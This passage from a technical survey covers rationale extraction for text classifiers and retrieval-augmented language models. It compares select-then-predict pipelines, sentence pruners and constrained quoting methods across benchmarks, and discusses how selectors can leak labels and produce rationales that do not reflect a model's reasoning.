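The selector keeps the highest-scoring window for each class. If three windows of a news article score 0.2, 1.7 and 0.9 for "left-leaning" and 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3 for "right-leaning", the selector keeps the second window for "left-leaning" and the first for "right-leaning". Removing the third window changes neither maximum, so the label cannot change. The selector is also idempotent, meaning that applying it again to the two remaining windows returns the same two windows.

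The gradients also stay the same, since only the winning windows affect the maximums. Training can therefore run in two passes. The first scores all the windows without storing the intermediate values needed for gradients, and the second processes only the winning windows and stores those values. Memory use depends on the number of winning windows, while computing time still grows with document length. Training on a single document of a million tokens can take nearly 100 seconds.

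The guarantee holds only if the classifier encodes each window separately, its score depends only on the windows that the selector keeps, and the selector makes the same choice in both passes. The loss is then zero, but only relative to the same classifier applied to all the windows. A model that reads the whole document at once could combine a fact on page 1 with another on page 9, and the guarantee does not cover the accuracy lost by encoding the windows separately. That loss is small only if the evidence for the label fits into one or a few passages, an assumption that Cadigan and colleagues call signal locality.

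The table compares MIL-BERT with ordinary BERT, which reads at most 512 tokens, and with Longformer, a transformer designed for longer inputs. The first two rows give accuracy, and the last two give micro F1, which pools the decisions for all classes.

| Dataset | MIL-BERT | BERT | Longformer | Median length in tokens | Most text MIL-BERT can keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan (news) | 92.3 | 92.0 | 95.7 | 544 | 2 windows of 256 |
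| 20 Newsgroups (messages) | 85.3 | 84.8 | 83.4 | 210 | 20 windows of 256 |
| EURLEX (EU laws) | 69.2 | 73.1 | 54.5 | 544 | 4,271 windows of 64 |
| Book summaries | 58.2 | 58.2 | 56.5 | 357 | 227 windows of 256 |

These results are weak evidence of how much accuracy is lost with short rationales, because the system could keep almost all of the text. More than half of the newsgroup messages fit into a single window. With one window per class, MIL-BERT could keep every window of a typical law or book summary.

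In a test on celebrities' tweets, which average about 77,000 tokens per person, MIL-BERT could keep at most three windows, or about 1% of the text, to predict gender. It reached a macro F1 of 0.783, compared with 0.726 for the best earlier system, which used word counts. For occupation, it scored 0.549 against 0.515. But it did worse on fame (0.430 against 0.551) and age (0.571 against 0.618). Cadigan and colleagues suggest that these two traits lack signal locality. Few single tweets reveal how famous someone is, whereas a phrase such as "my husband" can suggest a person's gender.

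The accuracy loss relative to the full text is unknown because nobody ran a comparable transformer on the complete collections. The rationales are also coarse. A window of 256 tokens is longer than many of the texts in the FRESH experiments, and a decision between eight occupations can depend on eight such windows.

### Reading everything and learning the rationale alongside

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, by Marc Brinner and Sina Zarrieß, avoids the loss of accuracy by letting the classifier read the whole text. A single BERT network outputs a label and, for each class, a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every token. A high value means the token is evidence for that class.

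The classifier trains on unaltered texts with the usual loss. To train the mask m, the program blends each token's vector x with an uninformative vector b, such as the one for padding. This produces two altered texts:

evidence only: m · x + (1 − m) · b

evidence removed: (1 − m) · x + m · b

The classifier then labels both texts. A mask scores better if the classifier still predicts the correct label from the first text and gives that label a low probability for the second. Other terms in the objective keep the mask small and favour unbroken passages. These steps adjust only the mask, so the classifier does not learn to do better on altered texts.

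Brinner and Zarrieß tested the design on film reviews and on 954 invasion biology abstracts, each labelled with the hypotheses its paper addresses. They compared it with a joint selector and predictor in the style of Lei and colleagues, and with an ordinary BERT classifier explained by Shapley value sampling, which adds a text's words in many random orders and measures how much each one changes the output.

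Sufficiency and comprehensiveness here are raw drops in the correct label's probability, averaged over shares from 5% to 95% of the text. Lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are therefore better.

| Data | System | F1 | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Ordinary BERT with Shapley values | 0.965 | −0.029 | 0.827 |
| Film reviews | Joint selector and predictor | 0.930 | −0.024 | 0.210 |
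| Film reviews | Full-text classifier with learned mask | 0.975 | −0.029 | 0.851 |
| Abstracts | Ordinary BERT with Shapley values | 0.776 | −0.012 | 0.587 |
| Abstracts | Joint selector and predictor | 0.753 | −0.052 | 0.367 |
| Abstracts | Full-text classifier with learned mask | 0.777 | 0.088 | 0.697 |

The new design lost no accuracy on either dataset. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute its small lead over ordinary BERT to chance variation between training runs. Training takes longer because it needs extra passes and the masks learn more slowly than the classifier. But labelling a new text takes hardly any extra time, whereas computing Shapley values can require hundreds of passes per text.

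Brinner and Zarrieß argue that their rationales are faithful because the classifier never depends on the mask, so the mask cannot steer it. In a jointly trained pipeline, the selector can leak a label to the predictor through its choice of words, so that the rationale determines the prediction instead of explaining it. Their mask is also trained to explain a classifier that is not adapting to the rationales at the same time. As further evidence, they cite deletion tests in which their masks had the highest comprehensiveness on both datasets and tied for the best sufficiency on film reviews.

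The argument about steering is convincing, but the test results are weaker evidence than they look. The masks were trained on almost the same task that the tests measure, so their high scores partly result from the design. Even so, their sufficiency on the abstracts was worse than that of the other two systems. The joint system's low comprehensiveness means that its predictor could often classify the leftover words if it received them. In normal use it never receives them, so the low score does not show that the system's rationales are unfaithful.

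Deletion tests also cannot show which words a model used when it had all of them. Suppose a review calls a film both "dull" and "lifeless", and either word would be enough for a negative label. A rationale with only "dull" gets a perfect sufficiency score even if "lifeless" had more influence on the original prediction. A comprehensiveness test would reveal the omission here, because the label would stay negative after "dull" was removed.

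Neither score rules out a small influence from a word outside the rationale. If a classifier gives a review a 51% probability of being negative, a word with a mask value near zero could still change the label. In a select-then-predict pipeline, the predictor would not receive that word.

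## Extracting evidence and answering from it with large language models

Large language models can be used to build the same kind of pipeline with little or no training. Suppose a tenant uploads a 30-page lease and asks whether dogs are allowed. A language model, or a small trained tagger, first copies the relevant clauses word for word. A program checks that each copied clause occurs in the lease. In a separate call, a language model then answers the question from those clauses without seeing the rest of the lease. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) places this kind of extraction between searching for documents and writing an answer.

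The second call has to start with an empty conversation, or the whole lease would still be in the model's input. Some extractors also reason in writing before they extract, such as the one in *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). The pipeline has to remove that reasoning before the second call, because it can contain conclusions drawn from clauses outside the extract.

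FRESH trains its predictor on rationales, but builders of these systems usually don't retrain the model that answers. A large language model was trained on so many kinds of text that it can usually handle a few sentences out of context. Without retraining, however, it can't learn to compensate for the extractor's typical mistakes.

### Pretrained knowledge as a second source

The answering model also has knowledge from pretraining. BERT has some too, but a FRESH predictor only chooses between a few labels, while a large language model can answer many factual questions without any document. Suppose a report says that a company was founded in 1987, and the extractor misses that sentence. The model may still answer "1987" from memory. The extract is the only part of the report that the model could read, but it doesn't account for the answer. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*,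 warn that language models also tend to override retrieved passages with their own prior knowledge.

Telling the model to use only the passages is not a reliable remedy. In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026) asked three models questions about aviation and space and told them to reply "No answer" if the passage did not contain the answer. This was the case for about a quarter of the questions. The published accuracy and recall imply that, under the paper's own method, two of the models still answered roughly 45% of these questions and the third about 70%. Some of those answers may have come from misreading the passage rather than from memory.

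Memorization can also hide part of the accuracy loss, because a model can give a memorized answer correctly even when the extract is poor. A question-only baseline would measure this effect, but the comparisons below do not include one, so they may understate the loss.

### Accuracy on full documents and on shortened ones

*Highlight-Then-Summarize* (Xia, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains from shortening, but its short texts are summaries rather than extracts. Its trained system lists evidence, writes a summary tailored to the question and then answers. The document remains available to the system throughout, so its benchmark scores don't measure the effect of hiding text.

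In a preliminary experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received each question and document and wrote a summary of about 460 tokens, 3% of the average document's length. Two other models then answered the question. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Answering model | Full document | Summary alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 97.4 | 94.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 72.6 | 93.0 | 96.7 |

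Both models did much better with the summary than with the document. But a summary written for a question can state the answer, so some of the gain may come from Sonnet's reasoning rather than from the removal of distracting text. Opus's lower score with both texts is weak evidence of distraction. The entire difference comes from the longest documents, where the percentages fit a group of only 23 questions, so two answers would account for it.

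Sentence-pruning systems are a better test of extraction because they delete sentences without writing new ones. In *Provence*, Chirkova, Formal and colleagues (2025) trained a small network that reads a question together with a retrieved passage and estimates how likely each token is to be useful. The system keeps a sentence if more than half of its tokens score above a threshold. The training labels came from Llama-3-8B, which answered questions from numbered sentences and cited the ones it used.

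In the main test, Llama-2-7B answered from five retrieved passages, whole or pruned, and another language model graded the answers. Chirkova and colleagues chose a weak answering model because it relies more on the passages. The share of text kept is in brackets.

| Questions | Full passages | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 71.8 | 72.3 (36%) | 70.6 (23%) |
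| HotpotQA (Wikipedia, several facts to combine) | 57.0 | 56.6 (31%) | 54.8 (16%) |
| TyDi QA (Wikipedia) | 73.9 | 70.9 (34%) | 70.2 (22%) |
| PopQA (Wikipedia) | 57.8 | 59.0 (30%) | 58.8 (24%) |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 80.7 | 80.6 (49%) | 80.1 (31%) |
| SyllabusQA (university courses) | 52.9 | 50.7 (36%) | 47.8 (23%) |
| RGB (news) | 93.5 | 95.8 (38%) | 96.3 (31%) |

The strict threshold lowered scores by 3.7 points on TyDi QA and 5.1 on SyllabusQA, so Chirkova and colleagues are too generous when they describe the losses as negligible or absent on all datasets. Course syllabuses differ from the web pages used to train the pruner. Llama is also unlikely to have memorised the details of particular courses, so it could not fill in missing sentences from memory.

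Pruning improved accuracy on PopQA and RGB, probably by removing distracting text. In RGB, two of the five passages are irrelevant by design. But RGB has only 200 questions, so the gain amounts to about five answers, while the smaller gain on PopQA was measured on 14,000 questions.

Deleting individual words lowered the score far more than deleting sentences did. LongLLMLingua, which considers the question when it removes tokens, cut 69% of the text for Natural Questions, and the score fell from 71.8 to 61.3. The method may have kept worse content, but the answering model had also never been trained on the kind of fragmented text that token deletion produces.

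### A retest with more distracting text

In Do, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *EnComp*, the answering models were newer and received 20 retrieved passages per question. The paper compares Provence with a new pruner, EnComp, which scores a sentence by how much its removal would make the passage less useful:

Δᵢ = z(q, P) − z(q, P∖sᵢ)

Here z(q, P) is the network's score for whether passage P helps answer question q, and P∖sᵢ is the passage without sentence i. During training, the program removes each sentence in turn to compute the difference. After training, the network predicts the differences for all sentences in a single pass, and the system keeps the sentences with the highest predictions.

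The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly match a reference answer. Two versions of Llama, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, answered from the full passages or from either pruner's extracts. Questions in the last three datasets require combining several facts.

| Questions | Text kept by EnComp | 8B, full | 8B, EnComp | 8B, Provence | 70B, full | 70B, EnComp | 70B, Provence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
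| Natural Questions | 20% | 37.2 | 36.2 | 34.2 | 39.1 | 37.7 | 37.0 |
| TriviaQA | 19% | 64.0 | 62.6 | 62.3 | 68.8 | 67.0 | 66.6 |
| HotpotQA | 14% | 31.1 | 33.2 | 30.0 | 38.2 | 38.1 | 35.4 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 12% | 25.6 | 26.2 | 22.5 | 30.6 | 32.2 | 26.1 |
| MuSiQue | 16% | 4.6 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 8.5 |

Averaged over the five datasets, EnComp's extracts raised the smaller model's score by 0.3 points and lowered the larger model's by 0.4. Provence's extracts lowered the smaller model's score by 1.6 points and the larger model's by 2.6. In these results, the larger model benefited less from pruning, perhaps because irrelevant passages hurt its answers less.

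The quality of the selection mattered more than its length. On 2WikiMultihopQA, EnComp, Provence and a third pruner, RECOMP, each kept about 12% of the text. The smaller model scored 26.2 with EnComp's extracts, 22.5 with Provence's and 15.8 with RECOMP's, compared with 25.6 with the full text.

Questions that combine several facts do not always suffer most from extraction, even though their evidence is spread out. EnComp lost one to two points on Natural Questions and TriviaQA but gained or stayed level on the other three datasets. It was trained on HotpotQA, where annotators had marked every sentence needed to combine the facts. Provence, which was trained on web search questions, lost the most on 2WikiMultihopQA, 4.5 points with the larger model.

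These gains may not carry over to classifying a single review or court decision. The "full" text in these tests is a set of search results, much of it irrelevant, so there is more to remove than in most single documents.

### Why copying needs enforcement

Unlike a pruner, a language model that writes out its quotations can misquote. Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025), in *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, told models to copy the shortest passages supporting each of 186 Czech and Slovak claims, but nothing forced the models to comply. The worst, Mixtral 8x7B, gave invalid output for 61.8% of the claims, often because the wording did not match the source.

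A wrong quotation can lead to a wrong answer. In one of Xia and colleagues' failure cases, the system found a relevant passage about the novel *The Vegetarian* but added a detail that wasn't in it, that prize judges had called the book unsettling, subtle and beautiful. The system then chose the wrong option.

Signé and colleagues prevent such additions while the model is writing. Their method, Constrained Hybrid Decoding, lets the model write freely until it produces an opening square bracket. From then on, a program sets a token's probability to zero unless it continues a passage in the source or closes the bracket. If the source contains "August 2, 1955" and the model has written "[August", it can continue with "2" but not with "1955". After the closing bracket, the model writes freely again.

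Signé and colleagues compare this with SEMQA, an earlier hybrid method in which the model writes its own quotations between brackets. According to their abstract, existing hybrid methods have an exact extraction accuracy below 40% in technical domains. That figure comes only from SEMQA with Mistral-Nemo on medical questions, where 37.1% of the quotations appeared word for word in the source. On the same questions, SEMQA reached 62.4% with Qwen3 and 79.5% with Llama 3.1. Constrained decoding reached at least 98.1% in every test. Signé and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to tokens such as "[S", which combine the bracket with a letter and so don't trigger the constraint.

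The clearest drawback is slower answers. On the medical questions with long source texts, an answer took 6.0 to 6.6 seconds, compared with 1.6 to 2.5 for SEMQA. Fluency hardly changed, but the effect on quoting the right words was mixed. With Mistral-Nemo, the F1 between quoted and correct words rose from 0.424 to 0.529 on a multiple-choice medical test, but fell from 0.516 to 0.390 on the aviation and space questions when the input included four distracting passages. The drop may have occurred because a model that starts a quotation with the wrong word can then only continue copying from that point or stop.

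The constraint guarantees a quotation's wording, but the model may still choose the wrong quotation. The model can also use all the passages while writing the rest of its answer. To make the method a select-then-predict pipeline, a builder would have to pass only the quotations to a second model call.

### Checking and repairing quotations

A program can instead check quotations after the model has written them, but a plain text search rejects many good ones. In *TenetBench* (2026), a language model judged answers against codes of professional ethics and quoted the words that broke a rule. Of its 1,343 quotations, 62% matched the answer exactly. Another 288 differed only because the model had left out formatting symbols, 133 were shortened or reordered, and 85 did not occur in the answer at all. A check should therefore ignore formatting but still reject shortened or reordered quotations,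 since leaving out a "not" can reverse the meaning.

Another option is to replace a faulty quotation with the closest passage in the source. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) did this when the two shared enough words. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the overlap between Qwen3-8B's quotations and the reference evidence was 12.8 out of 100 with instructions alone, 55.1 with constrained decoding and 61.9 with replacement. With Gemma 3 on biomedical questions, however, instructions alone did better than either constrained decoding or replacement.

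The highest overlap on ASQA, 75.1, came from a system that wrote its answer first and then searched for supporting sentences. Those sentences may be good evidence, but they did not influence the answer, so accurate quotations do not prove that a system answered from them.

### How well models choose the evidence

Choosing the shortest sufficient evidence is difficult for people too. In the fact-checking study, the average word-level F1 between two annotators' selections was only 48 out of 100. Qwen3 14B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 reached 56 and 55 against one of the annotators. These scores exclude claims for which a model's output was invalid, which may have been the harder ones. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 685 billion parameters, did no better than the medium-sized models.

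Recski and colleagues tested extraction on 100 pairs of a search query and a section of a research paper. In 53 pairs, the section contained nothing relevant. A tagger with 150 million parameters reached a word-level F1 of 53.6, compared with 48.7 for the best large language model, GLM-5. The tagger was trained on labels generated by Qwen 3.6 35B, which scored 46.7. The ranking is uncertain because the test included only 20 different queries.

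The tagger's advantage was precision, as 65% of the words it selected were relevant, compared with 45% for GLM-5. But it found only 45% of the relevant words, while Mistral Small, with a prompt that encouraged longer selections, found 73%. Recski and colleagues value precision because their system shows the extracts directly to readers. For a second model that answers from the extract, Mistral's longer selections might work better despite their lower F1 of 46.6, since that model can ignore surplus text but has no way to recover a sentence that was left out. The study measured only the extracts, so it did not test this.

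## What the guarantee covers and when it is worth the price

A select-then-predict pipeline guarantees that the predictor receives only the rationale. The guarantee doesn't cover the selector, which receives the whole text, so any word in the text may have influenced the selection.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH does not explain why the selector chose these words or how the predictor used them. In the film review from the beginning, the predictor may have relied on "drags", on "cheat" or on both, and it may have added associations from pretraining. FRESH also cannot narrow a rationale afterwards, so a 230-word extract from a long review remains the whole explanation.

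### How a selection can carry the label

Ordinary words can leak the label just as well as the commas and full stops in the earlier example. A selector could classify the whole review, then return "the" if it is positive and "a" if it is negative, since almost every review contains both words. If the selector classifies every review correctly, a predictor trained on these rationales is always right too. The guarantee holds because the predictor reads only the selected word, but that word doesn't explain why the review was classified as positive or negative.

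Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn this into a definition. Let v be a set of positions in the text, a the words at those positions, and E = 1 if the selector chose exactly v. The selection encodes the label y if, for some rationales that actually occur,

P(y | words at v are a, E = 1) ≠ P(y | words at v are a)

The right-hand side uses only the words, while the left-hand side also uses the fact that the selector picked them. If half the reviews are positive, knowing that a review contains "the" leaves the probability of "positive" at about 0.5, but knowing that the selector picked "the" raises it to 1.

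Jointly trained systems do learn such codes. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained a selector to pick a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit. The predictor named the digit with 96% accuracy, evidently from the pixel's position. They also proved that if the input fully determines the label and has at least as many features as there are classes, a joint system penalized for each selected feature does best by selecting at most one.

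Holvoet (2025), in *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, produced the same effect on text. On FEVER, a BERT model trained on the source documents without the claims reached 56% accuracy. Holvoet trained the joint design of Paranjape and colleagues with a penalty for selecting any word of the claim. Among systems that kept 10% of the text, the best selected none of the claim and still reached 80%, so the selector must have passed on the answer through its choice of words. Even without the penalty, some training runs produced models that selected only 2 to 4% of the claim and reached 75 to 77% test accuracy.

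A rationale can also look sensible and still hide the reason for the label. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives an example in which a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it classifies the review as negative, but it passes the word "disappointed" to the predictor, which also outputs "negative". The error appears to come from misreading that word, but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have changed the label.

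Sometimes the hidden word determines which other words matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. A heart scan is the best guide to the risk of death if the patient's level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful if the level is normal. A selector can use the troponin level to choose an image and then pass on only that image. *Hide&Seek* (2026) calls inputs like the troponin level switch features and studies how joint training conceals them.

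Large language models do this too. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 short reviews with one adjective for the reviewer's day and one for the film, and ended some reviews with an instruction to swap the adjectives. They prompted the model to select every word it had relied on, but in more than 70% of cases the model selected the adjective that applied to the film and left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

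### How far this applies to FRESH

Holvoet argues that a selector and predictor can learn a private code only if they train together. In FRESH, the predictor's errors never flow back to the selector, so training does not push the selector toward a code, and it would return words like "the" and "a" only by accident.

The scores nevertheless come from a model that has already made a prediction from the full text. Input times gradient ties the scores directly to that prediction. If the support model classifies a mixed review as negative, the praise ranks last and the predictor receives mainly complaints. The predictor trains on thousands of such rationales and can learn to exploit the pattern. The one-word rationale gave away the label in the same way in the invented dataset where every review contained both "charming" and "unfunny". Attention weights are tied less closely to the prediction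 because they have no sign.

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) concludes that if a black-box classifier determines the selection, the rationale is only as interpretable as that classifier. This is right about why the words were selected, but a reader still learns which words the predictor had.

Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether FRESH's selections contain label information by training a small network to predict a pipeline's output from the pattern of selected positions, without the words. For FRESH, the network was right 52% of the time on SST and 54% on IMDB, where chance is 50%. For the joint design of Lei and colleagues, it was right 60% and 69% of the time. On AG News, where chance is 25%, it was right 35% of the time for FRESH and 41% for the joint design.

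These results support the view that separate training reduces the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the results don't show that FRESH's predictor used the signal. The version described earlier removes the unselected words and renumbers the rest, so its predictor can't see the original positions. A second test used only counts of the capitals, certain punctuation marks and words in the rationale. On IMDB, these counts predicted FRESH's label 52.5% of the time, compared with 51.2% for the same counts from the full text and 57.8% for the joint design's rationales.

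Jacovi and Goldberg think that a selector trained without the task's labels could act as a true summariser, but say that no current model works this way. Pang and Lee's 2004 opinion filter came close, since it learned to recognise opinions without labels showing which reviews were positive.

### A check to run before trusting the rationales

A builder can test whether the words in the rationales justify the predictor's accuracy. The test needs a second classifier that knows what words usually mean for the label but has never learned the selector's habits. Jethani and colleagues, who worked with images and synthetic data, train one on inputs in which a random half of the features are hidden. For a FRESH pipeline, the procedure could be:

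1. Cut random extracts from the training texts, with the same length and shape as the rationales.
2. Train a classifier on these extracts and the true labels.
3. Test it on the selector's rationales for new texts.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the pipeline's.

With the toy selector, the pipeline scores 100%, but the check classifier scores about 50% because "the" and "a" appeared equally often with both labels in its training data. Holvoet's version of the test uses an ordinary full-text model as the second classifier. The gap was 33 points for the systems that avoided the claim and 3 to 7 points for the best ordinary systems.

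A moderate gap is harder to interpret. A check classifier trained on random extracts may have learned less because those extracts often lack the evidence, while one trained on full text was never trained on fragments. Training it on the selector's own rationales would remove both problems, but the classifier could then learn the selector's code, and the test would no longer detect it. FRESH's predictor is trained on those rationales, so its accuracy can't reveal a code either.

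The check also misses selectors that choose words to fit a decision already made. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, built one that used only a classifier's predicted label and how often each word occurs with each label. It returned the words in the review most typical of the predicted label. On Movies, where the classifier's accuracy was 92.5%, the check classifier scored 61.5% with one-word rationales, too low to pass. It scored 83.7% with ten words and 91.7% with fifty, both within the 10% drop that Hsia and colleagues allow.

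A builder can find this kind of influence by changing words outside the rationale and rerunning the whole pipeline. If replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" changes the selection and the label, then "Iran" affected the prediction even though the rationale omitted it.

### People in the predictor's place

To test the extracts with human readers, Jain and colleagues took 100 random texts each from Movies and MultiRC and showed every extract to three crowd workers. The workers chose a label, rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and rated how easy the extract was to read from 1 to 5. Accuracy is the share of extracts for which the majority label was correct.

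| Extract | Movies: accuracy | Confidence | Readability | MultiRC: accuracy | Confidence | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-marked | .99 | 3.44 | 3.82 | .87 | 3.50 | 4.16 |
| Random, contiguous | .84 | 3.18 | 3.80 | .65 | 2.85 | 3.49 |
| Random, scattered | .65 | 2.09 | 2.07 | .58 | 2.56 | 2.39 |
| Lei and colleagues, contiguous | .88 | 3.39 | 4.17 | .57 | 2.90 | 3.63 |
| Lei and colleagues, scattered | .84 | 2.97 | 2.90 | .66 | 2.45 | 2.19 |
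| FRESH, contiguous | .92 | 3.31 | 3.88 | .69 | 2.78 | 3.68 |
| FRESH, scattered | .87 | 3.23 | 3.63 | .65 | 2.60 | 2.50 |

Film reviews repeat their verdicts, so readers did well even with random spans. FRESH's spans improved their accuracy by eight points, halving their mistakes, but with 100 texts that gain is less than two standard errors, assuming the two sets of answers are independent. Being able to guess the label from an extract is therefore little evidence that the selector found the decisive passage. Selection made a clearer difference with scattered words, where FRESH beat random choice on Movies by 22 points.

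The readability ratings mostly reflect whether the text is unbroken. On Movies, random spans scored 3.80, almost the same as human-marked evidence and FRESH's spans. On MultiRC, readers were slightly less confident with FRESH's spans than with random ones.

Jain and colleagues conclude that FRESH's rationales are reasonably plausible. That is fair for film reviews, but on MultiRC, people made more than twice as many mistakes with FRESH's spans as with marked evidence. The study had no group that read the full texts, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy a human reviewer would lose by reading extracts.

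### Tasks where the reasons are not in the text

For some tasks, no extract is a good explanation, because the text never states the step that leads to the answer. One CoS-E question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. The answer is "have fun", which relies on the common knowledge that people have fun with friends. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith therefore tested pipelines in which one model writes an explanation in its own words and a second model answers from it.

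All the models were versions of T5, a network that maps text to text. The second model received the explanation and, for CoS-E, the answer choices, but not the question. CoS-E has an older version with three choices per question and a newer one with five. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Human explanation alone | Human explanation and input | Full pipeline | Input alone, no explanation |
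|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 97.67 | 98.72 | 89.11 | 90.95 |
| CoS-E, three choices | 84.84 | 90.42 | 53.47 | 69.16 |
| CoS-E, five choices | 68.63 | 80.84 | 45.45 | 61.75 |

Even with explanations written by people, adding the question back raised accuracy on CoS-E by 5.6 and 12.2 points. The explanations left out information because their writers assumed the reader knew the question. On e-SNLI the gain was only 1.1 points, probably because the writers were told to make their explanations self-contained.

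The full pipeline was about 16 points less accurate than a model that simply answered the question, on both versions of CoS-E. Poor explanations reduced accuracy more than missing context did. With three answer choices, the second model's accuracy fell from 84.84% with human explanations to 53.47% with generated ones. It rose to 62.00% when the explanations came from a model also trained to produce the answer, which suggests that a model explains answers better if it also learns to produce them.

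Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that pipelines suit information-finding tasks better than reasoning tasks. Their design is stricter than FRESH, which leaves the question visible and so would lose less from missing context. But a written explanation also weakens the guarantee, because the model that writes it has access to the whole input and can state the answer directly in the explanation, without having to encode it.

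### When to pay the price

A pipeline is worth some loss of accuracy when someone may later have to establish which text a decision was based on. The operator can store the extract with the label, and anyone with the predictor can then reproduce the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg describe how a person could dispute the result by pointing to words the selector wrongly ignored or by arguing that the extract supports another label. Developers can likewise trace errors to the selector or the predictor and fix the one at fault.

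The length of the rationale matters in such disputes. Jacovi and Goldberg compare two hypothetical selectors for a mixed review of a book holder. One gives the predictor only the word "nice", and the other gives it a range of good and bad points. The predictor outputs "positive" both times, but in the first case the selector has in effect made the decision. An auditor would need to examine the selector as well, so the operator should also keep the selector's scores.

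The pipeline does not guarantee that protected details such as gender have no effect on the predicted label. Leaving "she" out of the rationale hides the word from the predictor, but the selector has read it and may have chosen other words because of it. If the builder can list the protected details in advance, it is safer to delete them before any model reads the text, and a full-text model can then use everything that remains. A pipeline helps when nobody can list every clue in advance, because a person can check a short extract for indirect hints, such as the name of a women's college. The builder should still swap the protected details in test texts and see whether the labels change.

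When the aim is to shorten human review, the reviewer replaces the predictor, so the accuracy to measure is the reviewer's. Extracts look promising for long, repetitive texts like film reviews, but risky for questions like those in MultiRC. A full-text classifier can still provide a second label, as long as nobody presents the extract as the basis for that label.

The case for keeping the full-text model is strongest when errors are expensive, the evidence is spread out or the task requires reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg note that people can point to evidence for a decision without deciding any worse, and that in matters such as life-saving medical advice, a weaker model may be unacceptable however well it explains itself. They propose a different order of steps, called predict-select-verify:

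1. The predictor labels the full text.
2. The selector looks for an extract that supports this label.
3. The predictor classifies the extract alone, and the system accepts the extract only if the label is the same.

The predictor also trains on randomly cut texts so that it is used to seeing extracts. Predicting before selecting loses no accuracy relative to that predictor, and the selector cannot influence a label that has already been chosen. The reader learns that the extract is enough to produce the label, but the rest of the text may still have influenced the prediction. Many different extracts may pass this test, and the selector may show the one that looks most reasonable. In the Iran example, the system could label the review negative because of "Iran" and still present "disappointed" as its evidence.

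Supporters of built-in rationales reply that a classifier not designed to be explained is inherently difficult to explain, as *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* puts it. Namazov and colleagues' study of court cases supports this. The rationales extracted from their classifier did well on tests of faithfulness, but when a legal expert judged them for ten cases, alongside passages chosen by another expert, the classifier's apparent reasons differed substantially from the experts'. This may mean that the extraction failed or that the classifier relied on the wrong things, and an explanation added afterwards can't show which.
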